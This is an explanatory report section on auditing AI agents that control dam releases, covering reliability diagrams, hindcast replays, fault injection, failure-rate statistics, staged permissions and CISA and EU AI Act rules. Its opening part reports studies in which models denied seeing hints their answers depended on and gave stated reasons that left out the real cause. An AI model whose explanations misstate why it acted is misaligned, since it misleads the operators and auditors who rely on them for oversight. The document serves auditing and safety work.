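### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

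An agent built on a language model can also write out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text reads like an engineer's log, but it may not show what led to the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the text then look for the fault in the wrong place. A dam agent could similarly act on a reading from a stuck gauge but attribute its decision to a dry forecast.

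Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons match what determined its answer by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models denied seeing any hint, although the tests showed that their answers depended on it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. It also reports that some models corrected a mistake internally but left it in their written reasoning.

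Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and any explanation does leave something out. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites evidence that explanations help predict what a model will do, but adds that it is still hard to predict when they will mislead. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports one comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, and another in which the ease of monitoring varied sharply between model families. The written reasons are therefore a good place for an auditor to start, but they don't settle why the agent acted, and an omitted cause is a problem even if the agent hid nothing on purpose.

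An auditor can test a stated reason, though. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour follows. At a dam, it could work like this:

1. Take a record in which the agent wrote that it released water because too many forecasts showed the lake overfilling.
2. Swap in forecasts that stay within the risk tolerance curve on every day, and leave everything else unchanged.
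3. Run the agent 20 times, because language models often respond differently to the same input. If it holds the water in nearly every run, the stated reason has passed the test. If it still releases in 15 of the 20, something else drove the decision.
4. Restore the original forecasts and change something the agent didn't mention, such as a news report of flooding in another valley. If the release changes, the agent left out a cause.

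Designers can avoid much of this work by letting an ordinary program calculate the release. An auditor who feeds the stored forecasts to EFO will get 1,936 cfs every time. The language model can still collect reports and decide whom to ask, but the auditor does not have to rely on its explanation of the calculation.

### Do the probabilities match what happens?

An auditor can check the forecasts themselves by drawing a reliability diagram. The auditor groups the forecasts by the probability they gave, then plots how often the storm came in each group against that probability. If the forecasts are reliable, the points lie close to the diagonal. The numbers below are invented.

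| Forecast chance of a storm | Forecasts | Storms expected | Storms that came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 percent | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 50 percent | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Storms came more often than forecast in every group, and twice as often in the 5 percent group. But even if the forecasts were perfectly reliable, four or more storms would occur in that group about 14 percent of the time, and 15 or more in the whole table about 10 percent of the time. Seventy forecasts are too few to show that the system underestimates the chance of storms, and the 5 percent group, which matters most at this reservoir, is the hardest to check.

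A rank histogram uses more of the information in an ensemble. It charts the ranking test that Delaney and colleagues ran on the Lake Mendocino hindcasts, and its shape shows the kind of error:

- A flat chart means the ensemble is reliable.
- A pile-up at the high end means the forecasts are too dry, and one at the low end means they are too wet.
- Pile-ups at both ends mean the members are too close together, so the agent will be surprised more often than it expects.
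- A hump in the middle means they are too far apart.

Brodeur and colleagues found that hindcasts of the largest 1 percent of inflows at Lake Oroville were slightly too dry one day ahead and drier still three days ahead. An auditor should therefore draw a separate chart for each lead time.

### Replay on past forecasts

Reliable forecasts don't guarantee good releases, so an auditor can test the agent by running it through past winters using hindcasts and comparing its releases with those of other rules. *Accounting for Uncertainty of Ensemble Streamflow Predictions*, by Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, tests EFO this way at Prado Dam in southern California, using hindcasts for 1990 to 2019 and three storms scaled up to 100-year, 200-year and 500-year size.

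The choice of comparisons is the most useful part for an auditor. EFO at Prado let the lake hold about 40,500 acre-feet before flood operations began, compared with 20,000 under the current manual. Comparing it with the manual alone would not separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the extra storage. So the team also simulated an operator with the same extra storage and no forecasts, and one with perfect forecasts.

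| Rule | Normal storage limit (acre-feet) | Lake in the 200-year storms | Flooding of an airport inside the reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current manual | 20,000 | Above the spillway | Least often |
| Extra storage, no forecasts | 40,500 | Above the spillway | Most often |
| Extra storage with EFO | 40,500 | Below the spillway | In between |
| Extra storage, perfect forecasts | 40,500 | Below the spillway | In between |

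EFO also raised the average amount of water reaching the local groundwater basin by 5 percent. The replay indicates that the forecasts prevented the spill, but also that the airport would flood more often than it does today, even if the forecasts were perfect.

### Replay on forecasts that might have been

Synthetic forecasts can test the agent against many sets of forecast errors instead of one, but an auditor first needs to know whether they imitate real errors well enough. Brodeur and colleagues check this through the reservoir's behaviour:

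1. Tune a release rule on the hindcasts and run the lake with it. This gives one history of lake levels and releases.
2. Generate 100 sets of synthetic forecasts for the same years and run the same rule on each, which gives 100 more histories.
3. For each day, work out what share of the 100 synthetic lakes were lower than the hindcast lake. If the imitation is good, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent over many days.
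4. Do the same for releases, and draw a reliability diagram for the largest ones.
5. Check that the same lead times drive the releases in both cases. If the real forecasts mostly trigger releases one to six days ahead, the synthetic ones should too.

They applied this to two methods for making synthetic forecasts at five Californian reservoirs, each with three limits on how much water operators could safely release. The newer method, described in the previous section, did better in most cases.

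The 1997 flood at Lake Oroville shows why the check matters. With the hindcasts, the rule drew the lake down just far enough to avoid a spill. The older method's forecasts were too dry for large storms, and the lake spilled in all 100 runs that used them. In every one of those runs, the lake stayed higher before the flood than it did with the hindcasts, so the older method imitated the hindcasts poorly. An auditor who trusted its forecasts would have rejected the rule.

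With the newer method, the lake spilled in 38 of the 100 runs. If 38 percent is the right spill rate, a rule this risky would still pass a single replay 62 percent of the time. Brodeur and colleagues deliberately simulated a lake with no flood pool, so this rate doesn't estimate the danger at the real Lake Oroville.

The newer method has a gap that matters for auditing water losses. On 22 December 1996, the hindcasts led the simulated operator to lower the lake, probably because they showed an inflow peak two days ahead that never came. The operator did the same in few or none of the synthetic runs. An agent that passes this kind of replay may therefore still release too much water on false alarms. Brodeur and colleagues wrote that, as of 2025, nobody had used synthetic forecasts to test operating rules outside research.

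### Breaking the forecast on purpose

An auditor can also give the agent forecasts that are wrong in a known way. In the earlier ten-member example, EFO recommended releasing 864 cfs from a lake that held 100,000 acre-feet. The table shows what it would recommend with altered forecasts.

| Forecast given to the program | Release today (cfs) |
|---|---|
| Rise in storage 20 percent too small in every member | 533 |
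| As issued | 864 |
| Rise in storage 20 percent too large in every member | 1,196 |
| No members arrive, and the program counts none over the threshold | 0 |

A 20 percent error in the forecast changes the release by 38 percent in either direction. EFO can't detect such a bias, but a more capable agent might if it compared recent forecasts with the inflows that followed. The auditor can check whether it does.

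The last row shows a simple but serious programming fault. When the forecast feed fails, a program that counts dangerous members finds none, calculates a risk of zero and holds the water through the storm. It should instead raise an alarm and switch to a backup rule. Auditors can test other faults in the same way, such as a gauge that repeats its last reading, a storm that arrives a day early, or a false report of a chemical spill.

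Nobody should run these tests on a working dam. CISA and its partners advise operators to start on test equipment, move to realistic systems that include the actual control hardware, and only then try the AI in live operation. They also advise setting thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI.

### How many storms would it take?

After all this, a water authority might want proof from the agent's real record. Suppose the agent has handled n storms without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the storms are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

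(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.

| Storms without a failure | Years at five storms a year | Highest plausible failure rate per storm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% |
| 35 | 7 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 20 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 60 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 600 | 0.1% |

At five storms a year, an agent would need about 300 storms without a failure, or 60 years, to show a failure rate below 1 percent. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 475 storms, or 95 years. Even a 1 percent failure rate per storm isn't especially safe, because it means a 39 percent chance of at least one failure in ten years.

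The table understates the difficulty. Most storms are too small to test the agent, so 300 ordinary ones show little about how it would handle a 1-in-100-year flood. The count also restarts after each significant software update, because the earlier record is of a different agent. Pooling the records of 20 dams would give 100 storms a year, but a single weather system can hit several dams at once, and dams that share software can share its errors.

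Simulation can supply thousands of storms, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of real ones. If an agent handles 10,000 simulated storms without a failure, its failure rate in the simulator is probably below 0.03 percent. Suppose, though, that 2 percent of real storms involve something the simulator leaves out, such as a jammed gate or debris blocking the outlet, and the agent fails in a quarter of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.5 percent, and running more simulations won't lower it. Similarly, 100 synthetic forecasts for each of four floods are a good test of how the agent handles forecast errors, but they cover only four floods.

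Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving there are none, since one simulated failure gives engineers something to fix. It is also good for comparing the agent with a simple rule, since both can be tested on the same winters.

### Permission in stages

No record can prove that an agent is safe, so operators have to limit the mistakes it can make while they learn how it performs. The US Army Corps of Engineers can already do this for new operating rules by approving a deviation, a temporary permission to depart from a dam's manual. The Corps reports approving major deviations at Lake Mendocino for the water years 2019, 2020 and 2021 to 2026. It then published a draft environmental assessment of the proposed manual update and invited public comments until 16 August 2025.

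Operators had worked under deviations for seven winters by the time the Corps signed the new manual. At five storms a year, a record without failures would have ruled out only failure rates above about 8 percent per storm. The limit on extra storage matters more than the length of the trial because the outlet can usually clear the permitted extra water in less than two days, which gives operators time to correct a mistake.

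A water authority could introduce an agent the same way. Nobody has tested the following sequence.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write decision records without controlling anything | People run the dam as before |
| 2 | Recommend releases | A person decides, and records any disagreement |
| 3 | Release up to 1,000 acre-feet more than a simple rule requires, but never less | A false alarm wastes at most $200,000 of water, at $200 an acre-foot |
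| 4 | Hold a limited amount more than the simple rule allows | The outlet can clear the extra water within two days |

The third stage comes before the fourth because a cap on releases limits the losses from a false alarm but not from a miss. As long as the agent can't release less than the simple rule requires, its mistakes mostly waste water. A separate program still has to keep the agent's releases within the river's safe flow. The authority should also decide in advance which events would move the agent back a stage, such as a missing record, a release that broke a limit or a major software update.

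### What the rules require in late 2026

The guidance from CISA and its partners is not legally binding. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, which is close to the second stage above. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also say that explaining an AI's decisions to a regulator may be difficult, and that it is unclear whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. Operators must decide for themselves what failure rate to accept.

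The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for infrastructure don't apply yet. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other uses. Providers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logging and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act also covers foreign suppliers that sell AI systems in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

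Many dams may fall outside these duties altogether. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the supply of water as drinking water and waste water. They also cover only operators that a member state has formally designated as critical. As the law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the same software falls outside the category when a different operator uses it. Applied to dams, the draft would probably work out like this:

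| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Moves the gates to protect a dam run by a designated drinking-water supplier | Probably |
| Recommends releases to a dispatcher at the same dam | Probably not, because it only supports a decision |
| Moves the gates at a dam used only for flood control | Probably not, because the dam doesn't supply water |

The line between supporting a decision and performing a safety function is unclear even in the European Commission's examples. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk if it does so to support decisions about critical functions, but not if it does so for a human operator to check them.

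The draft also defines a safety component as one that protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, but an agent that releases too much water can flood a town without damaging the dam. The July regulation, which came after the draft, more broadly includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. Under that definition, a gate-controlling agent at a designated water supplier would qualify as a safety component even if its mistakes were dangerous only downstream.

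The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). Whatever they contain, agents installed before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
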